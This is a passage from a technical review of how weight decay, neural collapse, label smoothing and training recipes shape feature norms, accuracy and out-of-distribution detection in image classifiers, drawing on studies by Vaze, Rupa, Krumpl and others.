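With a weight decay of λ = 0.01, the network hardly learned: its accuracy was close to the 17% expected from guessing among six classes. The unconstrained-features model has a similar limit on weight decay, above which all its weights and features are zero.

The other three settings differ little. Removing weight decay lowered the AUROC by only 0.4 points from its value at λ = 0.0001, the setting that Vaze and colleagues use elsewhere. Good detection in this network therefore doesn't depend on weight decay. This fits the idea that feature norms just grow more slowly for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones, and it is evidence against any account that requires weight decay to shrink them. The best AUROC also came with the best accuracy, so the small differences might reflect better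 classification in general.

Vaze and colleagues report the norms only as curves and draw no conclusion from them about the gap. The plots for all four weight decay strengths have a scale marked from 0 to 10, so the mean norms apparently stayed in that range even without weight decay. The logarithmic theory would predict such slow growth over 200 epochs.

Vaze and colleagues also don't say which score they used for these AUROCs, but it is probably the maximum logit score (MLS), which they recommend. One of the main effects proposed for weight decay is that it shrinks the part of a feature perpendicular to the class-mean subspace. In a collapsed network, this shrinking doesn't change the MLS. The AUROC of the norm at each λ would have been more informative.

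### Shorter features for old and new classes

Lanzillotta and colleagues varied λ in continual-learning experiments that trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 ten classes at a time. They measured feature norms and the spread within classes, but not how well the network detected unfamiliar inputs. After the last task, they examined the features of all the earlier classes. They repeated this with different replay buffers, which store old images for the network to keep training on.

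The experiment is relevant to the norm gap because the size of the buffer affects how familiar an old class is. Without a buffer, the class is absent from the current training data and behaves much like an unfamiliar one, while a full buffer makes it an ordinary training class. Lanzillotta and colleagues report that stronger weight decay reduced feature norms and within-class spread "globally", which suggests that it shortened familiar and unfamiliar features alike.

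Knowing that both norms shrink isn't enough to tell how detection changes. If familiar features shrink from 10 to 8 and unfamiliar ones from 4 to 3.2, the gap falls from 6 to 4.8 but the ratio stays at 2.5. If the unfamiliar ones shrink to 2 instead, the gap stays at 6 and the ratio rises to 4. The published plots show the distance from each class mean to the overall mean, averaged over past classes, so they don't give the feature norms of individual images that a detector would use.

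In a related experiment, Lanzillotta and colleagues found that feature length also depends on the last layer's weights. When the network received new output weights for each new task, the class means grew longer from task to task. The new weight vectors started out shorter than those already trained, and shorter weights need longer features to produce the same logits. When the researchers scaled the new weights to match the old ones, the growth stopped. This considerable change in feature length had a negligible effect on accuracy and forgetting.

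They also cite work by Haas, Yolland and Rabus as evidence that L2 regularisation, another name for weight decay, helps separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. But the title of that work refers to L2 normalisation, which rescales feature vectors to a fixed length, so the work is not evidence about weight decay.

### The feature norm at the onset of collapse

Rupa measured norms and collapse in more detail, but only on training images. The main network had five fully connected hidden layers and learned to classify MNIST digits. Rupa measured collapse by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between class means, and counted the network as collapsed when this ratio fell below 0.01.

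Rupa first trained the network with cross-entropy for 200 epochs, which brought its training accuracy to at least 99%, then switched to squared error because cross-entropy alone did not produce collapse in the time available. Squared error penalises the squared difference between each logit and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. In a test run of 600 epochs with cross-entropy, the variance ratio never fell below 0.076, and the mean feature norm stayed between 11 and 25.

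Training with squared error shortens long features quickly. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the other logits are near zero, the cross-entropy loss is almost zero, but the squared error for the correct logit is (10 − 1)² = 81 because its target is 1. In the standard run, the mean feature norm fell from about 27 at epoch 10 to 1.06 at epoch 310, when the network collapsed.

Rupa repeated the experiment at four strengths of weight decay, with three random seeds each:

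| λ | Runs that collapsed | Epoch of collapse | Mean feature norm at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 380 ± 50 | 1.035 ± 0.087 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 290 ± 10 | 0.983 ± 0.006 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 297 ± 12 | 1.077 ± 0.025 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

In the nine runs that collapsed, the norm at collapse had a standard deviation of only 5.9% of its mean, although λ varied tenfold. The standard deviation was below 8% of the mean for all six combinations of network and dataset in the study. However, Rupa varied λ only for the fully connected network on MNIST, so the evidence that the norm doesn't depend on λ comes from that one combination.

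The norm at collapse differed much more between networks and datasets, so there is no single feature norm at which all networks collapse. The norm ranged from 0.90 for the fully connected network on CIFAR-10 to 5.87 for a ResNet-20 on MNIST. Training that ResNet-20 with the Adam optimiser instead of ordinary gradient descent raised its norm to 7.47.

The measured norm also depends on the threshold for collapse. If a variance ratio of 0.05 counts as collapse, the norm for the standard MNIST network is 1.81 ± 0.59 instead of about 1.08. Changing the threshold this way affects the norm more than a tenfold change in λ does.

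Weight decay did affect the speed of collapse. After the switch to squared error at epoch 200, collapse took about 180 epochs at the weakest setting and 90 to 97 at the next two. The squared error probably caused most of the shortening of the features. If weight decay alone had caused it, collapse under plain gradient descent should have taken roughly ten times as long at a tenfold weaker setting, but it took only about twice as long.

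At λ = 0.0005, the variance ratio stalled at about 0.03 and the norm stayed above the value it usually has at collapse. Rupa concludes that too little weight decay slows collapse and too much prevents it. But no run had zero weight decay, and the upper limit varies between networks. The ResNet-20, which Rupa trained with ordinary gradient descent, collapsed at λ = 0.001, twice the value that was too strong for the fully connected network trained with Adam.

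To test whether the norm at collapse depends on the starting norm, Rupa rescaled the weights of the last hidden layer at the end of the cross-entropy phase, when the mean feature norm was 16.2. Multiplying the weights by 0.3 reduced the norm to 4.9, and multiplying them by 3 raised it to 48.7. After the squared-error phase, the norm at collapse was 1.09 with the smaller weights and 1.05 with the larger ones, compared with 1.10 for the unchanged network. The time of collapse also hardly changed.

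All three starting norms were well above 1, so the experiment mainly shows the norm returning from above. The runs that started at 4.9 dropped slightly below 1 before rising again, which is some evidence of a return from below. Rupa describes the final norm as an attractor of training with squared error and weight decay, not as the cause of collapse.

These results apply to small networks and at most ten classes. When Rupa tried CIFAR-100, the ResNet-20 did not reach a valid collapse. The study also included no unfamiliar inputs. If the familiar norm at collapse is the same for every λ, weight decay could change the norm gap at that point only by changing the norm of unfamiliar features, which nobody has measured in this setting.

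### Squared error and the missing logarithm

Different loss functions explain why the norm stays steady in Rupa's experiments, while the equilibrium logit gap in the cross-entropy model grows as ln(1/Λ) when the combined penalty Λ weakens. Cross-entropy always falls as the logit gap grows, so only the penalty limits the gap. Squared error is lowest when the gap is 1 and rises above that, so the gap would stay finite even without weight decay.

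Rupa gives a simple formula for the squared-error case. With K classes, the symmetric arrangement of neural collapse and an equal penalty λ on weights and features, the feature norm at the minimum is

√(((K − 1)/K) × (1 − λ/2))

For ten classes and small λ, the predicted norm is about 0.95, close to the 1.05 measured for the fully connected network on MNIST. Because λ affects the prediction only through the factor 1 − λ/2, changing it from 0.00001 to 0.0001 changes the predicted norm by less than 0.005%.

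The table compares the two losses for ten classes, with equal penalties on weights and features and the same scaling of Λ in both cases.

| Λ | Gap, cross-entropy | Norm, cross-entropy | Gap, squared error | Norm, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 2.49 | 0.995 | 0.946 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 2.88 | 0.9995 | 0.948 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 3.22 | 0.99995 | 0.949 |

Even under cross-entropy, weakening the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.00001 is predicted to lengthen the features by only 12%. In Rupa's weakest setting, the norm varied by 8% between seeds, so three runs at each strength could easily miss a 12% change.

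A small extension of the formula suggests why the norm at collapse differs so much between networks, which the formula alone can't explain. If the weights have penalty λ_W and the features have penalty λ_H, squared error fixes the product of the weight norm and the feature norm at about (K − 1)/K, while the ratio of feature norm to weight norm is √(λ_W/λ_H). Multiplying both penalties by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. A different network design can change it, because the layers before the last determine how much the weight decay penalty increases when a feature gets longer. The norm would then depend on the network but hardly at all on λ, as Rupa found.

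Rupa's results show that the loss function can matter more than λ for the feature norm, but they don't rule out an effect of λ in an ordinary classifier trained with cross-entropy.

### Detection with and without weight decay

In *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition*, Rabin, Davis and colleagues (2024) trained ResNets for 500 epochs with and without weight decay on five combinations of known and unknown classes, three times each. They scored each image by the Euclidean distance from its feature to the nearest class mean and flagged images with large distances as unknown. They measured detection, but not feature norms or collapse.

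| Known classes | Unknown classes | Accuracy without / with decay | AUROC without / with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of CIFAR-10 | Other 4 of CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 94.6% | 68% / 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.0% / 94.8% | 65% / 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.0% / 73.8% | 55% / 73% |
| 100 of Tiny ImageNet | Other 100 of Tiny ImageNet | 62.7% / 65.5% | 53% / 69% |
| 35 aircraft families | Other 35 aircraft families | 79.4% / 80.7% | 65% / 66% |

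The AUROC rose by 13 points on average, far more than the 0.4 points in the experiment by Vaze and colleagues. The networks differ, but the choice of score probably explains much of the contrast. A distance score rates a very long familiar feature as unfamiliar. Suppose a class mean has length 10. A familiar feature of length 21 in the same direction is 11 away from it, while an unfamiliar feature of length 2 at right angles is only 10.2 away. The distance score therefore ranks the two features in the wrong order, even though their norms clearly separate them.

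Weight decay would improve such a score by limiting the length and spread of the features of familiar inputs, regardless of its effect on the norm gap. The results for label smoothing, which also stops the logits from growing indefinitely, support this explanation. Label smoothing raised the AUROC to 80% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, 74% for the reverse pair and 68% for Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy changed by +0.2, +1.1 and −0.7 points respectively, so better classification can't explain most of the improvement.

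On the aircraft images, though, label smoothing lowered the AUROC from 65% to 57%, and weight decay made almost no difference. The training settings may explain the weak effect of decay. Rabin and colleagues made λ inversely proportional to the number of parameters, which gives about 0.0001 for a ResNet-18 and 0.00005 for the ResNet-50 they used on aircraft. They also lowered the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 for the ResNet-50. Given these changes and the smaller dataset and batches, λ times the summed learning rate was about 40 times lower than on CIFAR-10.

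The comparison covers only two settings per dataset: no weight decay, and a single λ chosen for its validation accuracy. It therefore cannot show whether detection would keep improving at higher λ or peak, as accuracy usually does.

### Weight decay as a control on step size

Zhou and colleagues explained that when a normalisation layer follows the weights, weight decay acts mainly through the effective step size, which is how much one training step changes the weights' direction.

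A short calculation gives the size of this effect. Let w be a weight vector followed by normalisation. Its gradient is at right angles to w and has length g/‖w‖, where g is the gradient's length when ‖w‖ = 1. Each step of plain gradient descent lengthens w slightly through this sideways movement and shortens it through weight decay:

change in ‖w‖² ≈ η²g²/‖w‖² − 2ηλ‖w‖²

The two terms balance when ‖w‖⁴ = ηg²/(2λ). The angle through which one step turns w is then

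ηg/‖w‖² = √(2ηλ) radians

The gradient's size cancels out, so the rate of turning depends only on the learning rate and λ. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step turns the weights by 0.26 degrees for λ = 0.0001, 0.81 degrees for λ = 0.001 and 2.6 degrees for λ = 0.01. The large angle at λ = 0.01 may be one reason the network of Vaze and colleagues failed to learn at that setting. Increasing λ tenfold makes the weights 44% shorter and turns them about three times as fast.

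Without weight decay, w keeps growing, so its direction changes more and more slowly. If g stays constant and w starts out short, w turns by about 1/√(2t) radians at step t. If Vaze and colleagues used their usual batch size of 128, they trained for about 47,000 steps, and the angle per step would have fallen to 0.19 degrees by the end. That is not far from the 0.26 degrees for λ = 0.0001, which may be why the two settings gave such similar results. This estimate is rough because it ignores momentum and the falling learning rate.

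Batch normalisation also limits the features directly. In the 128-entry version of that network, the last normalisation layer gives each channel a mean square of 1 over the training images if its learned gain is 1 and its offset is 0. The activation function and averaging that follow cannot increase the mean square, so the root-mean-square feature norm of the training images is at most √128, or about 11.3, however large the convolutional weights are. Unfamiliar images can exceed this limit because their activations may have a different mean and variance.

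Features can grow past this limit only if the gains or offsets grow, so the effect of λ depends on whether weight decay also acts on them. If it does, stronger decay tends to shorten the features. If it does not, decay penalizes the length of the last layer's weights but not the length of the features, so stronger decay could lengthen the features. Zhou and colleagues found that weight decay in the last layer has a separate effect. Two experiments with the same λ can therefore produce different feature norms just because they apply it to different parameters.

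Transformers often normalise each feature vector separately just before the final layer. Rupa trained a small transformer with 128 feature entries and found a mean norm of 907 ± 141 before the last normalisation and 12.67 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between seeds for the latter. Unfamiliar inputs are normalised in the same way, so the norm gap after this step can only be small, whatever the strength of weight decay. A detector that uses the norm would probably work better if it measured the norm before this normalisation.

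### Coupled and decoupled decay

The same value of λ can also mean different things under different optimisers. Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, divides the gradient g of a weight w by a running estimate r of its typical size. Coupled decay adds λw to the gradient before this division, while decoupled decay, used in the variant called AdamW, applies the pull separately. With momentum left out, the two updates are

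coupled: w ← w − η(g + λw)/r

decoupled: w ← w − ηg/r − ηλw

Plain gradient descent doesn't divide by r, so coupled and decoupled decay are identical there. Under Adam, if r is 0.001, coupled decay pulls 1,000 times as hard as decoupled decay with the same λ. As the loss approaches zero and the gradients shrink, r falls, so the coupled pull gets stronger just when collapse would normally set in.

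*Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) kept total weight decay at 0.0005 and varied how much of it was coupled rather than decoupled, from none (AdamW) to all (Adam). It concluded that coupled decay is critical for neural collapse. Validation accuracy was similar in every configuration, so a network can classify well without collapsing. The paper did not measure detection of unfamiliar inputs.

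They support this with two theorems about sign gradient descent, a simpler optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. With decoupled decay, it fails to meet a necessary condition for collapse, but with coupled decay it can. The theorems don't cover AdamW itself.

The division may matter because it disrupts how cross-entropy gradients balance across classes. In a collapsed network, the last layer's weight vectors line up with the centred class means, so they add up to zero. The cross-entropy gradients for these vectors also always add up to zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the vectors, and weight decay gradually shrinks it towards zero. Using only the signs of the gradients breaks this balance. For one image and ten classes, the gradients for a given feature entry have one sign for the correct class and the opposite sign for the other nine. Equal steps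 then shift the sum by eight steps in one direction, which decoupled decay may be too weak to undo.

Rupa's small transformer used AdamW and still came fairly close to collapse, with a variance ratio between 0.015 and 0.021. This is compatible with the theorems because the ratio never reached 0.01 and the second phase of training used squared error, whose gradients do not generally add up to zero. But the result shows that AdamW does not rule out a large reduction in within-class variance.

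Decoupled decay can also be too weak to matter. Lanzillotta and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer using AdamW, with the learning rate and λ both set to 0.0001. According to their theorem, the perpendicular part of an unfamiliar feature would take about 69 million steps to halve at these settings. Each task lasted about 800 steps, which would shrink it by less than 0.001%. Any shortening of unfamiliar features in that network during a task must therefore have come from the loss rather than from weight decay.

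## Comparisons of accuracy and detection across models

Longer training, weight decay and better augmentation can all make a classifier more accurate, so researchers have asked whether accuracy itself predicts how well a classifier detects unfamiliar inputs. They found a strong link in early comparisons, but later comparisons of more networks showed that the link depends on how the networks gained their accuracy.

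### The correlation on small benchmarks

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues trained their small convolutional network in three ways and compared its closed-set accuracy with its AUROC for detecting new classes. The first was ordinary cross-entropy training, with the maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score. The other two were versions of ARPL, which learns a "reciprocal point" for each class to represent everything outside it, and scores an image by its largest distance from any reciprocal point. The comparison covered five benchmarks, from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with five choices of known classes for each.

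The Pearson correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 means that all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Accurate classifiers therefore tended to detect new classes well. The correlation does not show that they did so through larger feature norms, because neither detection score, MSP or ARPL, is the size of a logit. MSP compresses differences in feature norm, and ARPL adds a Euclidean distance to a cosine distance.

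The comparison also mixes differences between classifiers with differences between datasets. Digits are easy to classify and easy to tell from unknown digits, while TinyImageNet is hard in both respects. Accuracy and detection performance would therefore rise together across benchmarks even if accuracy had no effect on detection within any one of them.

The published standard deviations allow a rough check of whether the trend across benchmarks also holds within one. With ordinary training and the MSP, the network reached 64.3% accuracy and 68.9% AUROC on TinyImageNet, the hardest benchmark. A line from that result to a near-perfect one on digits rises by about 0.9 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the five choices of known TinyImageNet classes, so if the line held there, AUROC should have a standard deviation of at least 4.2 points.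 The actual figure was only 1.4. The line evidently doesn't hold within TinyImageNet, though this check doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy, because the choices also differ in their classes.

Vaze and colleagues add that the trend is less clear at very high accuracies, either because the AUROC has little room to rise or because the relation weakens. When they gave the stronger version of ARPL a better training recipe, its AUROC rose from 78.2% to 82.5% on TinyImageNet but fell from 99.7% to 99.2% on digits.

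### The argument from calibration

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain the correlation. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the labels it assigns with 80% confidence are right. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. A network that minimised it on unlimited data would therefore be perfectly calibrated. Vaze and colleagues assume that a network with a lower test error is closer to this ideal, and so has low confidence where it is likely to be wrong. If low confidence also marks new classes, the more accurate network should detect them better.

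Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. A classifier that gives every image a confidence of 90% and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence can't rank one image above another, so its AUROC is 50%.

The last step is weaker still, because calibration is defined only on images from the known classes. A network trained on cats and dogs could be perfectly calibrated on both and still label every fox "dog" with 99% confidence. The argument works only if the network responds to images from new classes as it does to difficult images from known classes. Vaze and colleagues made the same assumption when they argued that new classes should produce features with small norms because hard training images do.

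### Comparisons on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared pretrained networks of several designs, including the convolutional VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet families and a vision transformer. They took unknown classes from the full ImageNet database, which arranges its categories in a tree by meaning and has thousands beyond the usual 1,000. For each unknown class, they added up the distances in this tree to all the training classes, and used the totals to choose 1,000 "Easy" and 1,000 "Hard" classes.

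The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the Hard classes and 0.63 on the Easy ones. The difference makes sense if telling a hard new class from similar known classes requires the same fine distinctions as telling those known classes apart. The vision transformer did not follow the trend, but its pretraining had included categories that the test treated as unknown.

Within the ResNet family, the correlation was 0.99 on the Hard classes and 1.00 on the Easy ones. These networks differ mainly in depth, so deeper ResNets did both tasks better. Other changes that make a ResNet more accurate may not improve its detection. A similar test on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, gave a correlation of 0.97, but from only four ResNets. Four unrelated pairs of normally distributed values would have a correlation at least that high about 1.5% of the time, so the trend is probably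 real, but its strength is uncertain.

Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A Framework for Benchmarking Class-Out-of-Distribution Detection and Its Application to ImageNet*, extended the comparison to 525 public ImageNet classifiers and built a separate set of tests for each one. For every candidate new class, they averaged the network's softmax confidence over 150 images. They sorted the classes by this average into eleven groups of 1,000, from the easiest for that network to the hardest, and measured the AUROC on 50 other images per class.

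At the hardest level, all the networks were near chance. One very hard class is the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch butterfly, a training class. Every network labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs.

Over all 525 networks, the Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.65 between accuracy and mean AUROC. Among the most accurate fifth of the networks, it was only 0.34 to 0.43, depending on the difficulty level. Narrowing the range of accuracies lowers the correlation even if the underlying relation is unchanged. If accuracy and AUROC had a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.65, the correlation among the most accurate fifth would be about 0.37, so the drop doesn't show that accuracy matters less among these networks.

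Galil and colleagues also computed an AUROC for how well each network's confidence separates its correct labels from its mistakes on familiar images. This AUROC had a correlation with detection of 0.4–0.5 over all the networks and 0.54–0.77 in the most accurate fifth. The calibration argument is more convincing when it is based on this measure, because the AUROC depends on how a network ranks images and not on whether its probabilities are right.

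They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one aspect of training. Knowledge distillation, which trains a network to imitate another network's output probabilities, improved detection most at the middle and higher difficulty levels. Pretraining on the full ImageNet database helped more at the easier levels. But that database also supplied the unknown classes, so the networks may have seen them during pretraining.

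These correlations were also measured with the softmax score. When Galil and colleagues used the maximum logit instead, detection got worse in most of the networks, though it improved greatly in some vision transformers. If accurate classifiers detected new classes through their longer features, we would expect the maximum logit to improve detection in more of the networks.

### The TinyImageNet ladder

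Correlations across networks don't show what happens when a researcher improves one network step by step. Vaze and colleagues did this with their small network on TinyImageNet, using 20 known classes and 180 unknown ones, and reported accuracy and AUROC after each change. The table starts with the network trained for 100 epochs and scored with the maximum logit score (MLS), which they used for all later steps.

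| Change | Accuracy | AUROC | Gain in accuracy | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 100 epochs | 64.3% | 69.6% | – | – |
| 200 epochs and a cosine learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% | 13.4 | 5.2 |
| CutOut augmentation | 77.6% | 75.4% | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| RandAugment instead of CutOut | 79.8% | 76.6% | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 600 epochs with two learning-rate restarts | 82.5% | 78.2% | 2.7 | 1.6 |
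| Gradual warm-up of the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 85.3% | 84.0% | 1.1 | 1.0 |

CutOut hides a random patch of each training image, and RandAugment applies random distortions. Vaze and colleagues report a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and AUROC across the series of models.

The gain in AUROC per point of accuracy varies widely. From the starting point to the end of the warm-up step, accuracy rose by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about 0.5 points of AUROC per point of accuracy. Label smoothing raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6, or 2.7 per point. At the earlier rate, AUROC would have risen by only 0.8 points. Label smoothing must therefore have improved detection in some way that accuracy doesn't measure. A correlation across all the steps doesn't show this difference because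 nearly every step raises both numbers.

The paper's main text gives this step, from the seventh to the eighth point in its plot, as an example of longer training. That appears to be a mistake, because in the detailed breakdown both points have 600 epochs and the difference between them is label smoothing. The step that lengthened training, from 200 to 600 epochs, added 1.6 points of AUROC.

Even that step isn't a clean test of training length, because it also added the learning-rate restarts. The step from 100 to 200 epochs changed the schedule too. Longer training probably helped, particularly early on. Vaze and colleagues explain that the 57.7% AUROC usually quoted for the MSP on this benchmark came from networks trained for only 30 epochs. Their own simplest network, also scored with the MSP, reached 68.9% after 100 epochs.

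Two classifiers with nearly the same accuracy can also differ in detection. On the bird benchmark, Vaze and colleagues compared ordinary training with the MLS, which reached 86.2% accuracy, to an improved version of ARPL, which reached 85.9%. ARPL's AUROC was 4.8 points lower on the less similar species and 3.8 points lower on the more similar ones. The two methods were much closer on ImageNet.

### One architecture with 56 training recipes

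Comparisons across architectures can't show whether accuracy or another property of the architecture improves detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, avoided this problem by studying only ResNet-50 networks trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 networks that had been trained in different ways.

The unfamiliar images came from eight test sets. Two contained new classes similar to those in ImageNet, three contained less similar photographs or textures, and two were MNIST (digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The last contained synthetic images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

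Detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), then worsened. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 up to that point, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over all the networks.

The correlation of −0.082 probably understates the decline considerably because of how it was computed. Krumpl and colleagues report that even the overall correlation of 0.04 is highly significant, which requires many thousands of data points. They must have counted each combination of network, detector and test set separately, which gives 9,408 results. Differences between detectors and between test sets then add noise. Their paper also lists each network's AUROC averaged over all detectors and test sets. Among the 26 networks more accurate than the original, these averages have a rank correlation with accuracy of about −0.5.

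The rising part of the curve comes mostly from adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. Stronger alterations lower its accuracy on ordinary images, from 75.9% with no alteration, which amounts to ordinary training, to 56.2% with strong alterations. The average AUROC fell from 88.9% to 74.5% between the same two settings. The rise is therefore mainly evidence that one unusual kind of training harms both accuracy and detection.

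Part of the rise also follows from arithmetic. If a is the accuracy, then

AUROC = a × (AUROC for correctly labelled familiar images) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for misclassified ones)

where both parts compare familiar images with the same unfamiliar ones. For the MSP, Krumpl and colleagues found an AUROC of 90.7% for correctly labelled images and 67.7% for misclassified ones. If these two values stayed fixed, each extra point of accuracy would raise the overall AUROC by 0.23 points, because familiar images would move from the harder group to the easier one. A 20-point rise in accuracy would add 4.6 points of AUROC without any change in how the network treats unfamiliar images.

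The effect depends on the detector. For KNN, which measures the distance from a feature to its near neighbours among the training features, the two values were 89.1% and 84.0%, so the same rise in accuracy would add only one point. For GRAM, which uses statistics of activations from many layers, both values were 89.7%, so the rise would add nothing. This fits the finding that MSP rises steeply with accuracy and KNN rises modestly.

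The fall in AUROC must have another cause, because the same arithmetic would keep raising the AUROC as accuracy improved. Krumpl and colleagues also found the rise and fall when they examined correctly labelled and misclassified images separately.

### The recipes and detectors behind the fall

Accuracy above the original level didn't always come with worse detection. These networks show how much the recipe mattered:

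| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| AutoAugment | 77.5% | 89.5% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| timm A3 | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
| timm A2 | 79.9% | 86.7% |
| timm A1 | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| timm A1h | 80.2% | 75.7% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 74.3% |

The first four networks have almost the same accuracy, but their AUROCs span more than ten points. Timm A1 and A1h also match in accuracy but differ by nine points in AUROC. Among the ten networks that Krumpl and colleagues class as "improved training", the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is only about −0.2. Accuracy itself is therefore unlikely to cause the fall in AUROC, and the more plausible cause is training techniques that raise accuracy and also change the features.

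AugMix and AutoAugment distort an image but leave it with a single label. MixUp blends two training images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and divides the label in proportion to the area. TorchVision 2 combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger augmentation and weight averaging over training. The network trained this way was the most accurate of the 56 but the second-worst detector by average AUROC. The lowest average, 70.6%, came from the network with the strongest adversarial training in one series.

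Krumpl and colleagues examined the features of four networks and found that the mean feature norm of ImageNet test images fell from the original recipe to MixUp, then to CutMix, and furthest with TorchVision 2. The features also varied less, and with TorchVision 2 the share of near-zero entries was more than a hundred times as large. The following table gives the false acceptance rate on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, for two detectors:

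| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| MixUp | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

The shorter features alone can't explain the worse results for the maximum logit, because shrinking every logit by the same factor doesn't change how the images rank. The logits of familiar and unfamiliar images must have moved closer together relative to their spread, and the published distributions do overlap more with each recipe. Krumpl and colleagues report feature norms only for familiar images, so their results don't show whether the norm ratio fell or the directions of the features changed.

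ReAct clips very high activations before it computes a score. In the original network, unfamiliar images have lower but more variable activations on average, and clipping removes the peaks that could make such an image look familiar. The newer recipes change this pattern, so clipping no longer serves this purpose. Detection also got much worse with SCALE, which rescales the activations. It barely changed with GRAM or with GEN, a score computed from the softmax probabilities, and did not get worse with KLM, another score based on the classifier's output.

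A detector can be sensitive to the training recipe and still perform well overall. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, with GRAM second. The kind of unfamiliar image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, the training recipe alone 10%, and the detector alone 7%. The particular pairing of recipe and detector explained another 21%, so a single correlation between accuracy and detection is of little use for predicting how well a given detector will work on a given network.

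The study also casts doubt on the calibration argument's assumption that more accurate networks are better calibrated. The expected calibration error, which is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy, was 3.6 points for the original network and 41.3 for the more accurate TorchVision 2. Good calibration didn't ensure good detection either. Timm D had a calibration error of only 3.0 points and an accuracy of nearly 80%, but its average AUROC was 83.5%, well below the 88.9% of the ordinarily trained network.

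Krumpl and colleagues also ran a small test of four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. These were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, whereas Galil and colleagues had found that some vision transformers were the best detectors of all. Pretraining on the full ImageNet database may explain part of the difference, since it can expose a network to the classes it later has to reject.

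### How label smoothing limits the logit gap

Label smoothing produced the largest gain for its accuracy in the TinyImageNet ladder, and it is also part of the recipe with the worst detection among the improved ones. Its effect on the logits follows directly from the loss. With K classes and smoothing s, training replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with 1 − s + s/K, and gives every other class a target of s/K. Cross-entropy is lowest when the softmax probabilities equal these targets. The best logit gap between the correct class and each of the others is therefore

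m = ln((1 − s + s/K) / (s/K)) = ln(1 + K(1 − s)/s)

With ten classes and label smoothing of s = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the loss is lowest when the logit gap between the correct class and each other class is ln 91, or about 4.5. The corresponding gap is about 5.2 for 20 classes and 9.1 for 1,000. Without smoothing or weight decay, the gap would keep growing with the logarithm of training time. With smoothing, more epochs can bring more training images to the optimal gap, but widening the gap further raises the loss.

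Smoothing reverses the outward push on features that are already long. In the earlier example, with logits of 1, 0.2 and −0.4 per unit of norm and the first class correct, the outward push at norm 10 was 0.00027. With s = 0.1 the push becomes

(Σ_k q_k z_k − Σ_k p_k z_k) / ‖h‖

where q_k is the smoothed target for class k. At norm 10 this is about −0.073, an inward pull hundreds of times as strong as the old outward push. At norm 3 it is +0.011, so the feature still grows. The two regimes meet at a norm of about 3.2. The smoothed loss therefore fixes a preferred length for a given direction, which ordinary cross-entropy doesn't.

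The limit applies to the logits, not to the feature norm, which also depends on the length of the last layer's weight vectors. Smoothing also does not act directly on unfamiliar images, which have no targets.

MixUp similarly limits the gap between logits. If a training image is 70% cat and 30% dog, the best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, and the best gap between the two logits is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Training mostly on blends does little to push the network towards large logits for any image, including the unblended ones it is tested on. RegMixup, which uses MixUp as an added regulariser, still had an average AUROC of 88.1% in the study by Krumpl and colleagues, so blended images don't always harm detection.

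### Why smoothing can help or hurt

A limit on the logits can help or hurt detection, depending on where the unfamiliar images lie. Suppose that familiar images have maximum logits from 4 to 20 and unfamiliar ones from 1 to 6, so some familiar images score below some unfamiliar ones. If smoothing moves the familiar images to between 4 and 5 and the unfamiliar ones to between 1 and 3.5, the two ranges no longer overlap, even though their means are closer together. But if many unfamiliar images resemble a training class closely enough to reach the same limit, the familiar images no longer have larger logits than they do.

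The first case is a plausible explanation for the TinyImageNet results. The network trained on only about 10,000 images, each seen 600 times, so it had ample time to become overconfident. Smoothing could have both reduced the spread of the familiar logits and improved accuracy. This is a guess, because Vaze and colleagues didn't report the two distributions with and without smoothing.

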